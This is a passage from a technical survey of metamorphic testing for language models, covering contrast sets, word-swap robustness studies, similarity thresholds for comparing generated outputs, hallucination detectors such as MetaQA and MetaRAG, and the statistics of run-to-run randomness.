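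Welbl and colleagues also checked 100 successes of each kind by hand. Valid questions that had a different answer or none made up 84% of those with swapped names, but only 51% of those with swapped words. Most of the rest were ungrammatical or made no sense, like "Who built the monks?", and some still had the original answer (5% for names and 15% for words). A good model should arguably reply "no answer" to a nonsensical question too, so not all the invalid cases were false alarms.

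### Contrast sets

Writing the edits by hand avoids most of these problems. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the people who build a test set also make small changes to its items that typically change the right answer. The altered versions of an item form its contrast set. In a test set about debates, for example, "Should uniforms be worn at school" becomes "Should uniforms be banned at school", which changes the right answer for an argument that uniforms emphasise social divisions from "against" to "for".

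In formal terms, a contrast set C(x) is a sample of texts x′ within some distance ε of x, together with their right answers g(x′). A model is consistent on it if

f(x′) = g(x′) for every x′ in C(x)

In practice the experts judged for themselves what counted as a small change. In their results, Gardner and colleagues also required the model to get the original right. They did this for ten datasets, and the table shows four of them. The first two columns for reading questions are F1 scores, which give credit for partly correct answers. All other figures are percentages of items or sets.

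| Task | Original test | Altered items | Original and altered items all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Yes/no questions about a text | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Statements about two pictures | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Reading questions with arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |

The altered items weren't much harder for people. The researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets, using items that others had written, and scored 93.9% on altered film reviews, compared with 94.3% on the originals. The largest drop on any of the four was 6.8 points.

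Contrast sets aren't metamorphic tests, because scoring them requires the right answers. But the film reviews give an idea of how much a discrepancy relation would have caught without those answers. BERT got both versions right in 77.8% of pairs. If it was as accurate on these originals as on the whole test set, it got only the original right in about 16% of pairs and only the altered version right in about 6%, which leaves almost no pairs with both answers wrong. Since there are two labels and the edit reverses the right one, a model that gets exactly one version wrong gives both the same label, which violates the relation. A script that only compared BERT's two answers would therefore have found nearly all its errors.

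Writing the edits took one to three minutes per item for most datasets, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand items. Gardner and colleagues thought this would be very hard to automate, because a program that can reliably change the right answer usually has to be able to do the task already. Welbl and colleagues were more optimistic about swapping names from a list, probably because the task was different. Almost any unrelated name makes a reading question unanswerable, but changing a review from negative to positive means finding and rewriting every criticism in it.

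### Tests of newer models

*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 50 LeetCode programming problems. A language model changed the problems by swapping a decisive word, such as "max" for "min", up to ten times in succession. The researchers then ran the programs written for the changed problems on the tests for the *original* problems. A program counted as having adapted if it failed these tests, since passing meant it still solved the old task. Only 54% of programs adapted when the prompt kept the original function name.

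That figure is hard to interpret because it uses the weakest form of "different", which counts any broken program as adapted. The models failed about 8% to 15% of the problems even before the changes. The figure also covers prompts with up to ten swaps, and programs failed the original tests more often as swaps accumulated, so the share that adapted after a single swap was presumably lower than 54%.

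But some of the programs that didn't adapt may have been reasonable. If the description asks for a minimum but the function is still called something like "findMax", it isn't obvious whether the user got the description or the name wrong. When Ismailov and Asanova gave the function a neutral name, the share that adapted rose to about 66%. Versions of the models that reason before answering did no better. Their programs passed the original tests 1.6 points more often, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

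The study also includes an edit that looks relevant but leaves the correct output unchanged. One problem asks for the number of segments in a string and defines a segment as an unbroken sequence of non-space characters. The researchers replaced "characters" with terms such as "glyphs" and "phonemes", and counted it as a failure when all six models still split the string at its spaces. But renaming the characters doesn't move the spaces, so the count stays the same and the original program is still a sensible answer.

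They also deleted words from the prompts. When the function name was kept, about 85% of programs still passed after the researchers had deleted what they describe as 90% of the prompt. They regard this as excessive stability, but the models may have recognised a well-known problem from its name and given the user what they probably wanted. It is also unclear how much was deleted. In the detailed description, each step removes 10% of the *remaining* words, which would leave about 35% of the words after ten steps.

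Negation can still cause complete failures in edited models. *Model editing* changes a single fact in a trained model without retraining all of it. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes an edit that changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. Afterwards, the models confidently continued "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". After an edit stating that her language was *not* English, they also answered "English" to the positive version. The paper's explanation is that the edit trains the model when to output "English" but never when not to. These results count strongly against the editing methods but are only weak evidence of how unedited models handle negation.

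Humanity's First Exam gives a rough idea of how often the models of late 2026 miss changes. Missed changes account for about 8% of the wrong responses, and the best model got only about 2% of responses wrong. If the same share applies to that model's wrong responses, it missed a change less than once in 500 responses.

### Does training for stability make models less responsive?

Suppose training makes a model give the same output for every text within some distance ε of x. If even one of those texts has a different right answer from x, the model must be wrong about that text or about x. Such texts are common, because inserting "not" is a smaller edit than most paraphrases.

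Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) used image classifiers to demonstrate the problem in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Some of the classifiers were mathematically guaranteed to give the same output after small changes to a picture. The researchers made changes within the guaranteed range that altered what people saw in the picture, and these classifiers still gave the old label, as the guarantee required.

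Chen, Ji and Evans looked for the same effect in language. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on natural language inference in several ways, then searched for word replacements that caused errors. An antonym replacement succeeded if the predicted label stayed the same, and synonym replacements succeeded if it changed. Lower success rates are better in every column.

| Training method | BERT, antonyms | BERT, synonyms | RoBERTa, antonyms | RoBERTa, synonyms |
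|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 57% | 37% | 56% | 31% |
| A2T (synonyms chosen to fool the model) | 57% | 22% | 57% | 20% |
| SAFER (random synonyms throughout training) | 63% | 11% | 67% | 10% |
| Balanced (synonyms and antonyms) | 34% | 26% | 33% | 28% |

SAFER produced by far the most stable models, but also the least responsive ones. This was hard to see from accuracy on the original test texts, which fell by only 0.2 points for BERT and 1.6 for RoBERTa. A2T made both models considerably more stable with almost no change in responsiveness, so greater stability doesn't always reduce responsiveness.

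SAFER's synonym lists may have caused part of its problem. The researchers chose synonyms by the similarity of their word vectors, which is often high for antonyms too. If some antonyms got into the lists, the training directly taught the models to treat them as harmless. The absolute rates for antonyms are also uncertain, because some replacements, like the one in the weather example, would not have changed the correct label.

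The balanced method adds two terms to the usual training objective. In one version they are

α · d(x, E(x)) + β · max(0, m − d(x, D(x)))

where E replaces words with synonyms, D replaces one with an antonym, and d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts. The first term pulls the synonym version towards the original. The second pushes the antonym version away until it is at least m from the original, and α and β set the weight of each term. The table gives the results for a closely related version. It beat normal training on both kinds of test, but its models were much less stable than SAFER's, so some of the trade-off remained.

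Image classifiers show a similar pattern. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports fairly high robustness to both kinds of change when a classifier is trained on them at the same time, but recommends against training on one after the other. It also reports that an earlier algorithm for making label-changing images often got the new labels wrong, so people had to label the images.

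Training a model to be more responsive can also make it worse at answerable questions. Welbl and colleagues retrained BERT on questions with swapped names, labelled "no answer". The share of questions for which their search succeeded fell from 54.7% to 18.9%. The overall F1 score stayed at 76.5, but it rose from 76.0 to 80.7 on unanswerable questions and fell from 77.1 to 72.2 on answerable ones, which suggests that the model had started to reply "no answer" too often. The same kind of retraining helped when the training texts contained only one possible number, date or person, so that a model could learn to answer without using the whole question. In that setting, it improved results on texts with several candidates by up to 10.9 points.

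Niu and Bansal trained their dialogue models to give the original reply a lower probability after a negated message than after the original message. After this training, VHRED's score against the original replies fell from 6.06 to 5.01 on negated messages, as intended, and was no worse than before on ordinary messages. But when human judges compared replies to ordinary messages, they preferred the original model in 41% of cases and the retrained model in 34%.

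All these experiments used small models trained for a single task, so the size of the trade-off in current models is uncertain. A team that retrains a model on its equivalence violations can measure the effect by running the same discrepancy tests before and after. If responsiveness has dropped, the team can add the discrepancy violations to the training data. The methods of Niu and Bansal and of Chen, Ji and Evans don't need a right answer for the altered text, because they only use the fact that the answer should differ from the original's.

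## Comparing outputs in generation tasks

Exact comparison works for labels but fails for most generated text, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Cho and colleagues distinguish syntactic equivalence, where two outputs have the same form, from semantic equivalence, where they have the same meaning. Syntactic equivalence is enough for comparing labels, but tests on summaries, translations and free-form answers need to check semantic equivalence, which a script can only estimate.

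The distance template therefore replaces equality with a limit:

D(M(x, p), M(P(x), p)) ≤ α

Most measures give a similarity score, where 1 means the outputs are the same and values near 0 mean they are unrelated. The distance D is then 1 minus the similarity, so requiring a similarity of at least 0.6 is the same as setting α = 0.4.

A violation is weaker evidence of an error for generated text than for labels. Suppose that applying P to x doesn't change which outputs are acceptable. If all acceptable outputs are within α of each other, a violation proves that at least one output is wrong. Otherwise, a model can violate the relation with two acceptable outputs.

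For a question like "What is the capital of Chile?", G contains little more than "Santiago" and a few sentences that say so, but for a summary G is very large. If an article contains twelve equally important facts and a summary has room for five, two good summaries picked at random share only about two facts on average (5 × 5/12).

### METAL's three measures

Hyun and colleagues use a different measure for each of METAL's three generation tasks. For question answering, they turn the two answers into vectors with Google's Universal Sentence Encoder and compare the vectors, using a similarity of 0.6 as the cut-off for treating the answers as equivalent.

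For summaries, the similarity score is the average over the sentences, and the cut-off stays at 0.6. An average can hide a serious error. If four sentences of a five-sentence summary are unchanged and the fifth is unrelated to the original (similarity 0), the average is 0.8. With two unrelated sentences it is 0.6, which is still not below the cut-off. The result also depends on how the tester pairs the sentences. Pairing them by position would penalise a summary in which the only change is that the first sentence has moved to the end.

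The third measure is for the top-ten lists of the information retrieval task. For each item in the original list, the tester finds the most similar item in the follow-up list and notes how far its rank has moved. With n items, and r(i) for the rank of the best match for item i, the distance is

D = (|1 − r(1)| + |2 − r(2)| + … + |n − r(n)|) / n

The cut-off is 2. Here is an invented example with four items from an article about a flood:

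| Rank | Original list | Best match in the follow-up list | Its rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A river flooded the town on Monday. | The town flooded on Monday. | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Two bridges closed. | Two bridges were shut. | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 300 people left their homes. | About 300 residents had to leave. | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | The mayor asked for aid. | The mayor requested aid. | 1 | 3 |

The differences add up to 6, so the distance is 6/4 = 1.5 and the relation holds. But no reordering of a list of four can violate it, because even a complete reversal gives a distance of 2, which does not exceed the cut-off of 2. In a list of ten, a reversal gives 5 and a random order gives 3.3 on average, so the cut-off suits METAL's lists but not shorter ones.

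The formula also detects missing facts poorly. Suppose the follow-up list has "The school choir won a prize" instead of the item about the 300 residents. The formula still matches the original item about the residents to the most similar follow-up item, which might be the one about the bridges at rank 3. The rank difference for that original item then falls from 1 to 0 and the distance falls from 1.5 to 1.25, although the list has lost a fact and gained an irrelevant one. A tester can fix this by setting a minimum similarity for a match and counting unmatched items separately.

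### Requiring generated text to differ

METAL has a discrepancy template for classification but none for generation. The obvious counterpart to the distance template is

D(M(x, p), M(P(x), p)) ≥ β

where P changes the right answer. A violation proves an error if every acceptable output for x is at least β away from every acceptable output for P(x).

The limits α and β need not be equal, because α must be at least the largest distance within one set of acceptable outputs, while β must be at most the smallest distance between two such sets. Suppose a question about a story has the answer "a cat" and the tester changes the cat to a submarine. The two sets of acceptable outputs are then far apart, so β can be larger than α. A pair of outputs whose distance is between α and β then satisfies neither relation, and the tester can have a person look at it.

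In other cases β has to be smaller than α. Suppose a timetable lists a train at 9:15, and the tester changes this to 9:45. "The train leaves at 9:15" and "The train leaves at 9:45" are nearly identical, but each is right for only one of the timetables. "9:15" and "You can catch it at a quarter past nine" look very different, but both are right for the first timetable. No single cut-off on the similarity of wording can separate the good pairs from the bad ones, but extracting the times and comparing them exactly would.

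### The thresholds in LLMORPH

LLMORPH measures the similarity of two outputs with a small model from the BERT family and has separate thresholds for equivalence and discrepancy relations. Cho and colleagues describe two outputs as equivalent at 0.8 and different at 0.4 by default. On this description, a pair that scores 0.6 is neither equivalent nor different, so it violates whichever relation the tester is checking.

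Their explanation of how they chose the thresholds suggests the opposite. They started from METAL's 0.6, examined pairs of outputs by hand and picked the thresholds that kept 75% of the true positives, aiming to reduce false positives. Elsewhere in the study, a true positive is a violation that exposes a real fault. Raising the equivalence threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 can only add violations, so it could not have removed true or false positives. Reporting an equivalence violation only below 0.4, and a discrepancy violation only above 0.8, would have removed some of both.

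| Similarity | Equivalence, as the tool paper describes it | Discrepancy, as the tool paper describes it | Equivalence, if the thresholds were meant to reduce alarms | Discrepancy, if the thresholds were meant to reduce alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Pass | Violation | Pass | Violation |
| 0.6 | Violation | Violation | Pass | Pass |
| 0.3 | Violation | Pass | Violation | Pass |

The two accounts are compatible if "true positive" here meant a pair correctly recognised as equivalent (or as different). But then the 0.8 threshold would cause false alarms for a quarter of the equivalent pairs. The tool paper's wording is more direct evidence, so 0.6 probably counts as a violation of both relations. LLMORPH users can check this by running the comparison functions in `func_or.py` on a pair that scores about 0.6.

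The thresholds in METAL and LLMORPH are not safe to reuse with another similarity model, because two models can score the same pair of texts quite differently. It is safer to label a sample of output pairs as "same meaning" or "different meaning" and choose a threshold by comparing the scores of the two groups. The sample should include repeated answers to an unchanged input, since their wording can also vary.

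Errors in the comparison matter more when real failures are rare, as do bad perturbations. If 5% of output pairs differ in meaning, a threshold that flags 80% of those pairs and 5% of the others produces more false alarms than correct detections.

### Where similarity scores go wrong

Some errors are common enough to handle separately. For example, Cho and colleagues traced 31% of their false alarms in question answering to mismatches between "unknown" and a reworded refusal. Recognising such replies first and treating them all as the same answer solves this problem.

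Relation extraction, where the model states how two people or things in a text are related, poses another problem because more than one answer can be correct. Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, so a model can answer "son" the first time and "successor" the second and be right both times. A better similarity model wouldn't help, because the two words mean different things. The tester has to ask for all the relations, or give the model a list of labels and say which takes priority.

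Negation causes the opposite error, a score that is too high. "The museum is open on Mondays" and "The museum is not open on Mondays" differ by one word but contradict each other. Zheng and colleagues used MeTMaP, a set of metamorphic tests, on the vector search used in document retrieval. They report that the search often ranked sentences with a similar structure above sentences with the right meaning. This evidence is about search, but LLMORPH also uses vectors to compare outputs. With this weakness, an equivalence test would miss a model that reversed its answer, and a discrepancy test would raise a false alarm when the model correctly added "not".

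One way to handle negation is to search for it directly. *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024) reports that *SemMT*, a method for testing translation software, uses regular expressions (search patterns for text) to extract logical relations and quantifiers. A pattern for words like "not", "all" and "at least" is crude, but it detects words that a whole-sentence score tends to underweight.

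### Entailment, extracted facts and judges

A tester can check whether each output entails the other instead of measuring their similarity. If they do, they have the same meaning. This handles negation well in principle, since contradictory sentences don't entail each other. A short answer such as "Santiago" is not a statement, so the tester must first combine it with the question.

Two-way entailment is too strict for summaries, because two good summaries that select different facts don't entail each other. The tester should require only that they not contradict each other. The most relevant accuracy figures, from Chen and Besenk, are for filtering perturbed inputs rather than comparing outputs, so a tester should check the method on labelled pairs before relying on it.

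A third approach is to split each output into separate facts and compare the two lists. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) takes a similar approach, breaking an answer into claims and checking each against the source documents. It does this because many detectors give only one score for the whole answer, which doesn't show where the problem is.

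Counting shared facts is not enough, though. If F₁ and F₂ are the sets of facts in two outputs, a natural distance is

D = 1 − |F₁ ∩ F₂| / |F₁ ∪ F₂|

Two good five-fact summaries that share two facts have a Jaccard distance of 0.75 (1 − 2/8). If two five-fact summaries agree on four facts but contradict each other on who won an election, the distance is only 0.33 (1 − 4/6), so the tester has to treat a contradiction as more serious than an omission.

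The most flexible method is to have a language model judge whether two outputs mean the same thing. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *When Knowledge Changes*, did this for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes an answer from passages retrieved from a collection of documents. They changed the documents, the retrieved passages or the search settings, then compared the answers before and after. One judge determined whether the evidence for the original answer was still intact, and so whether the answer should stay the same. Another judge compared the answers and was also given the question and the passages, which should help with cases like "son" and "successor".

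Kim and colleagues used the judge for only some comparisons. A script compared numerical answers exactly, and a fixed rule counted declining to answer as a violation if the evidence was intact and a pass if it was not. The rule works because they kept only questions that the system had first answered correctly. Without that filter, the system might decline both times, which should pass an equivalence test.

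The method's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of faults found, was between 0.927 and 1.000 on five datasets. The best metric from RAGAS, a toolkit that scores one answer at a time, reached 0.570. These figures are weak evidence of the judge's accuracy, because four of the datasets had numerical answers, which the script compared. The first answer was always right, so any changed number was wrong. This guaranteed a near-perfect score for changes to the input that left the evidence intact.

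The fifth dataset, RepLiQA, has free-form answers about invented people and places. It is the only one used to test the judge on answers. For this dataset, the researchers also used a language model to compare answers with the reference answers, so an error that affected both comparisons would not lower the F1 score.

Their test runs also show how hard it can be to specify what a discrepancy test should require. Adding a statement that contradicted the documents caused the most violations on every dataset, between 11.5% and 27.6% of tests. The original statement usually remained, so keeping the old answer was sometimes reasonable. When the judge decided that the answer should change, the system could pass by adopting the new fact or by pointing out the conflict. This requirement is better than a minimum distance because an unrelated wrong answer does not satisfy it.

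### Relations for translation

The catalogue by Cho and colleagues lists 24 relations for translation, drawn from 14 studies. Under many of them, similar sentences should have similar translations. *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (He and Meister, 2019) compares the grammatical structures of translations. If "The boy reads a book" becomes "The boy reads a letter", the two translations should have nearly the same structure.

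*Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (He et al., 2020) checks whether a phrase has the same translation in different contexts. The comparison must allow for differences that grammar requires. For example, "a long report" is "ein langer Bericht" in German when it stands alone, but "einen langen Bericht" in "She wrote a long report".

Both kinds of test can miss two translations that are bad in the same way. *Towards General Error Diagnosis via Behavioral Testing in Machine Translation* (2023) therefore uses thresholds to check that the original translation has a high quality score and that the difference between the two translations is small. If both conditions hold, the second translation is probably good too.

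For discrepancy, Gupta and colleagues (2020) start from the premise that sentences with different meanings should not have the same translation, as *SemMT* (2020) explains. Their tool, PatInv, either uses BERT to replace a word with one that is not a synonym, or removes a meaningful word or phrase. It then reports an error if the two translations are identical. As a relation for removed words, with p as the prompt to translate into Spanish:

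> *Removed-word translation.* If x₂ is x₁ with one meaningful word or phrase removed, then M(x₂, p) ≠ M(x₁, p), assuming no single translation is correct for both sentences.

If "The doctor examined the injured child" and "The doctor examined the child" get the same Spanish translation, the software has either dropped "injured" from the first or added it to the second. A script can detect this without a similarity model, a threshold or a Spanish speaker.

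The assumption that sentences with different meanings have different translations fails more easily when a word is replaced than when one is removed. "I bought a watch" and "I bought a clock" have different meanings, but "Compré un reloj" is a correct Spanish translation of both. PatInv can also miss errors, so its passes are less reliable than the errors it reports. If the software drops "injured" but uses a different verb the second time, the translations differ and the error goes unnoticed.

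### Relations for summaries

Requiring a minimum distance between outputs works badly for summaries because one decisive fact may take up very few words. Suppose an article reports that a council approved a bridge, and the tester changes "approved" to "rejected" throughout. If four of the summary's five sentences stay the same and the fifth has a similarity of 0.9 to its earlier version, the average similarity is 0.98. A model that handled the change perfectly would fail almost any discrepancy test based on that average.

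It is better to check the changed fact and ignore the rest:

> *Changed-fact summary.* Let c be a fact that a good summary of article x₁ must include, and let c′ be a fact that contradicts c. Let x₂ be x₁ with c replaced by c′ throughout. If M(x₁, p) includes c, then M(x₂, p) must include c′ and not c.

The tester needs only two yes/no checks on the second summary, and an entailment model or a judge can do both. In the bridge example, the second summary must state that the council rejected the bridge and must not state that the council approved it, but its other sentences can change freely.

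The relation assumes that the new article makes sense. If the tester changes the vote but leaves in a sentence about when construction will start, a careful summary might mention the inconsistency. Changing a well-known fact is also risky, because a model might rely on its training and "correct" the article. Kim and colleagues avoided a similar problem by keeping only questions the model could not answer without the documents. Articles about invented people and places serve the same purpose.

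### Turning answers into new questions

In question answering, the tester can often avoid comparing free text altogether. The catalogue includes relations in which the first answer becomes part of a second question:

> *Answer check.* Let x₁ be a question and *a* the model's answer to it. If x₂ asks whether *a* is the correct answer to x₁, the model must answer "yes" to x₂.

If a model answers "Who wrote *Emma*?" with "Jane Austen", the follow-up question is "Did Jane Austen write *Emma*?" Any answer except "yes" contradicts the first one. The first output can have any wording, but the second is a label that a script can compare exactly. As in the shortest-path test, the tester needs the first output to write the follow-up input.

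*Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a method called MetaQA. The model gives a short answer, then writes several sentences that mean the same as the answer and several that negate it. If the answer is that baseball is Japan's most popular sport, one variant is "The sport with the highest popularity in Japan is baseball" and another is "Baseball is not the most popular sport in Japan". Finally, the model judges each variant separately as true, false or uncertain.

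If the answer is right, the model should accept the synonymous variants and reject the negated ones. Each expected verdict scores 0, each opposite verdict scores 1, and "not sure" scores 0.5. MetaQA averages these scores over all variants to get the hallucination score, and flags the answer if it is 0.5 or more. For example, if the model accepts two of three synonymous variants and rejects the third, then rejects two of three negated ones and is unsure about the third, the score is (1 + 0.5)/6 = 0.25 and MetaQA does not flag the answer.

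Yang and colleagues compared MetaQA with SelfCheckGPT, which asks the same question repeatedly and checks whether the answers agree. These are the averages over three sets of questions, all for GPT models:

| Method and model | Share of flagged answers that were wrong | Share of wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MetaQA, GPT-4o | 69.9% | 50.4% |
| SelfCheckGPT, GPT-4o | 62.5% | 30.6% |
| MetaQA, GPT-3.5 | 61.5% | 68.6% |

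MetaQA is clearly better than SelfCheckGPT on GPT-4o, but it still misses about half the wrong answers. GPT-4o got 147 (about 18%) of 817 questions about common misconceptions wrong. The reported rates imply that MetaQA flagged roughly 91 answers, of which 67 were wrong, and missed the other 80 wrong answers.

Results on weaker models look better than they are because those models are wrong so often. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, GPT-3.5 was wrong 55% of the time. MetaQA's F1 score for detecting wrong answers was 0.717, but flagging every answer as wrong would have scored 0.71.

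Like other consistency tests, MetaQA can't detect a wrong answer that the model gives for every wording. Changing the wording makes wrong answers less likely to repeat than asking again in the same words, but it doesn't give the model any new information.

Sok, Luz and Haddam (2025), in *MetaRAG*, add that information by checking the variants against documents. Their method splits an answer from a RAG system into single facts, then makes synonymous and opposite versions of each. A language model decides whether the retrieved passages support or contradict each version:

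| Verdict from the passages | Penalty for a synonymous version | Penalty for an opposite version |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 0 | 1 |
| Not sure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Contradicted | 1 | 0 |

The score of a fact is its average penalty. The score of the whole answer is the highest score of any fact in it, so good facts don't offset an invented one. If the answer's score were an average instead, an answer with one fact scoring 1 and nine scoring 0 would score only 0.1.

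The choice of opposites matters in both methods. "Baseball is the least popular sport in Japan" is the opposite of "Baseball is the most popular sport in Japan", but both would be false if football were the most popular sport and baseball the second. Documents with this ranking would contradict both versions, so the original claim would score only 0.5 instead of 1. MetaQA avoids this by prompting for direct negations, while MetaRAG allows either antonyms or negations.

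A claim that the passages don't mention also scores exactly 0.5, because the right verdict on every version is "not sure". Sok and colleagues give the same value as an example threshold. In one place they flag answers whose scores exceed the threshold, and in another they flag answers whose scores reach it. Only the second rule catches a claim that the model made up and the documents neither support nor contradict, which is a typical hallucination. A tester should therefore use the second rule or set the threshold slightly below 0.5.

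Taking the highest score also makes false alarms more likely for long answers. If the checking model wrongly scores 2% of correct facts above the threshold, and these errors are independent, it will flag 2% of correct one-fact answers but 33% of correct answers with twenty facts (1 − 0.98²⁰). Sok and colleagues tested MetaRAG on a company's private documents, so other teams need to measure this error rate on their own documents.

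## Sets of outputs and random variation between runs

The typo relation assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same text and prompt, but language models often don't. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, then usually draws one at random, so two runs on the same input can produce different outputs. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model is supposed to take the most probable option every time.

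A model's output can vary even at temperature zero. Cho and colleagues note that some models still choose at random between options with equal scores, and Zheng and colleagues also point to hardware and implementation effects. In *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured the variation at this setting by uploading material such as medical exam questions and credit card records to four document services, in four file formats and three times per format. The underlying models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, are no longer the newest. In the worst case, only 11% of the inputs got the same decision all three times. These services do more than call a model (one of them runs code to read the file), so the model may not have caused all of the variation.

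### What chance does to a single test

Suppose a model labels a review "positive" with probability 0.9 and "negative" with probability 0.1, and a perturbation leaves these probabilities unchanged. If the runs are independent, the two labels differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. This affects both templates:

- If the right answer stayed the same, the equivalence test fails 18% of the time, although the perturbation had no effect on the model.
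- If the right answer changed, the discrepancy test passes 18% of the time, although the model ignored the change.

The equivalence violation still proves that one of the two labels is wrong, but not that the perturbation contributed to the error. A tester who saw such violations after swapping letters might retrain the model on misspelled reviews, which would probably not help, because the model makes the same mistakes on correctly spelled ones.

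A good model can also fail by chance. A model that answers "positive" 90% of the time before the change and "negative" 90% of the time afterward still fails 18% of discrepancy tests.

Over many texts, the failure rate is a fair estimate of how often the two outputs differ, even with one run per text. But it includes differences that would have occurred without any perturbation. To measure those, the tester can run each text twice. Let qᵢ be the probability of label i for the original text and rᵢ its probability for the perturbed text. Then the outputs differ with these probabilities:

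- original and perturbed text: 1 − Σqᵢrᵢ
- two runs of the original text: 1 − Σqᵢ²
- two runs of the perturbed text: 1 − Σrᵢ²

Subtracting the average of the last two from the first gives

excess = ½ Σ(qᵢ − rᵢ)²

which is zero only if the perturbation left every probability unchanged. For example, if the chance of "positive" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the labels differ in 42% of tests. Repeated runs differ in 18% of cases for the original and 48% for the perturbed text, an average of 33%, so the excess is 9 points. Both baselines are necessary. If the chance of "positive" had risen from 0.6 to 0.9 instead, a tester who repeated only the original text would have found *fewer* mismatches with the perturbation than without it.

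### METAL's set templates

METAL's set-equivalence template requires one output to match every output in a set O, and its set-distance template requires that output to be within distance α of every output in O. The outputs in O come from running the same text repeatedly or from running versions of it that state who is asking. Hyun and colleagues described the person asking in 21 ways: 3 by gender, 3 by age, 10 by race and 5 by orientation.

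These templates are strict because they require every variant to match the original output. If each of 21 variants independently matches 95% of the time, all 21 match only 0.95²¹ ≈ 34% of the time. For all of them to match in 95% of tests, each would have to match about 99.8% of the time. The matches aren't independent, though, because every variant is compared with the same original output. If that output differs from what the model usually gives, most of the variants fail together.

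Allowing a few mismatches makes the test less likely to fail by chance. If each variant again matches 95% of the time, at least 19 of 21 variants match in about 92% of tests. But a model that always treated one group worse than the others could pass this version every time. For fairness, it is better to keep the groups separate and compare their failure rates over many texts. METAL's experiment kept the groups separate.

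The set-distance template depends on the first output in another way. The other outputs must each be close to the first, but they don't have to be close to each other. With cosine similarity, a common way to compare vectors, two outputs that each score 0.6 against the first could in principle score as low as −0.28 against each other. Comparing all pairs avoids this and needs no more calls to the model.

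In METAL's question-answering experiments, the three models failed about 90% of the fairness tests, which add a sentence mentioning a group to the input. Random variation between runs could have caused many of these failures, but probably not PaLM's, because its answers hardly varied over 20 runs of the same input. The added sentence probably changed PaLM's answers, but any extra sentence might have had a similar effect, so the changes don't necessarily show unfairness. Adding a sentence that mentions no group, such as "The following text is asked by a person", would have been a useful control.

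Low variation doesn't mean that the output is good. Llama 2 varied least of the three models when listing information from articles, but Hyun and colleagues found that it often returned recommendations and manual texts when it failed to interpret the input.

### When a set relation measures chance

Zhang and colleagues used strict relations of this kind, one of which requires the same decision in all four file formats. With one run per format in each comparison, an average of 41% of comparisons violated it. A model that gave its usual decision 90% of the time in every format would violate it in 34% of comparisons (1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴, with two possible decisions), so the 41% alone is poor evidence that the format matters.

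Other results from the same study are better evidence. On a set of health and demographic records, accuracy averaged 93% with plain text files but 68% with CSV files, which store data as tables. Random variation would not have concentrated the errors in one format.

Another of their relations requires that, with three runs per format, the runs either agree in every format or disagree in every format. The average violation rate was 45%. But three runs are too few to establish whether a model is stable on an input. For the model that gives its usual decision 90% of the time, three runs agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73%. The chance that the runs agree in all four formats or disagree in all four is then 29%, so this model would violate the relation 71% of the time even though the format had no effect on it.

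### Taking the majority

The simplest remedy is to run each text several times and compare the most common labels. The table shows how often these differ when the perturbation has no effect and there are two possible labels.

| Runs per text | Usual label has probability 0.9 | Usual label has probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 48% |
| 3 | 5% | 46% |
| 5 | 2% | 43% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 39% |

Taking the majority label across runs works well when the model strongly favours one label, but it hardly helps on borderline texts, even with nine runs. It can also hide a real effect. If a perturbation lowers the chance of the right label from 0.95 to 0.6, the majority will usually stay the same, yet users will get the wrong label eight times as often.

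Voting can't correct an error that occurs in most runs. Zhang and colleagues found that a form of vote aggregation brought only limited improvements. A strategy based on the choice of file format reduced violations by up to 44%, which fits the evidence that CSV files caused many of the errors.

### Comparing distributions

Guderlei and Mayer proposed statistical metamorphic testing in 2007 for programs whose output is partly random. It compares many outputs for the source input with many for the follow-up input. Yoo, in *Metamorphic Testing of Stochastic Optimisation*, sets out the procedure:

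1. Make the follow-up input from the source input.
2. Run the program N times on each.
3. Use a statistical test to check whether the two sets of results could have the same mean.
4. Report a likely fault if the test rejects this, and a pass otherwise.

Yoo reports that Guderlei and Mayer tried the method only on a program with built-in randomness that computed a function of the normal distribution. Yoo applied it to simulated annealing, a partly random search method, used here to choose software features within a budget. Changing the order of the features in the input should not affect how good the chosen set is. The verdict is only probable and depends on the statistical test and N.

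Since labels have no mean, a tester can compare how often each one occurs. Suppose a model answers "positive" in 18 of 20 runs on the original review and in 12 of 20 on the perturbed one, a drop of 30 percentage points. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.065, which means that differences at least this unlikely would arise by chance in about 6.5% of cases if the perturbation had no effect. The same rates over 50 runs each (45 and 30) give a p-value of about 0.001. Judging a single text therefore takes dozens of runs, but a tester can judge a whole relation from a few runs on each of many texts.

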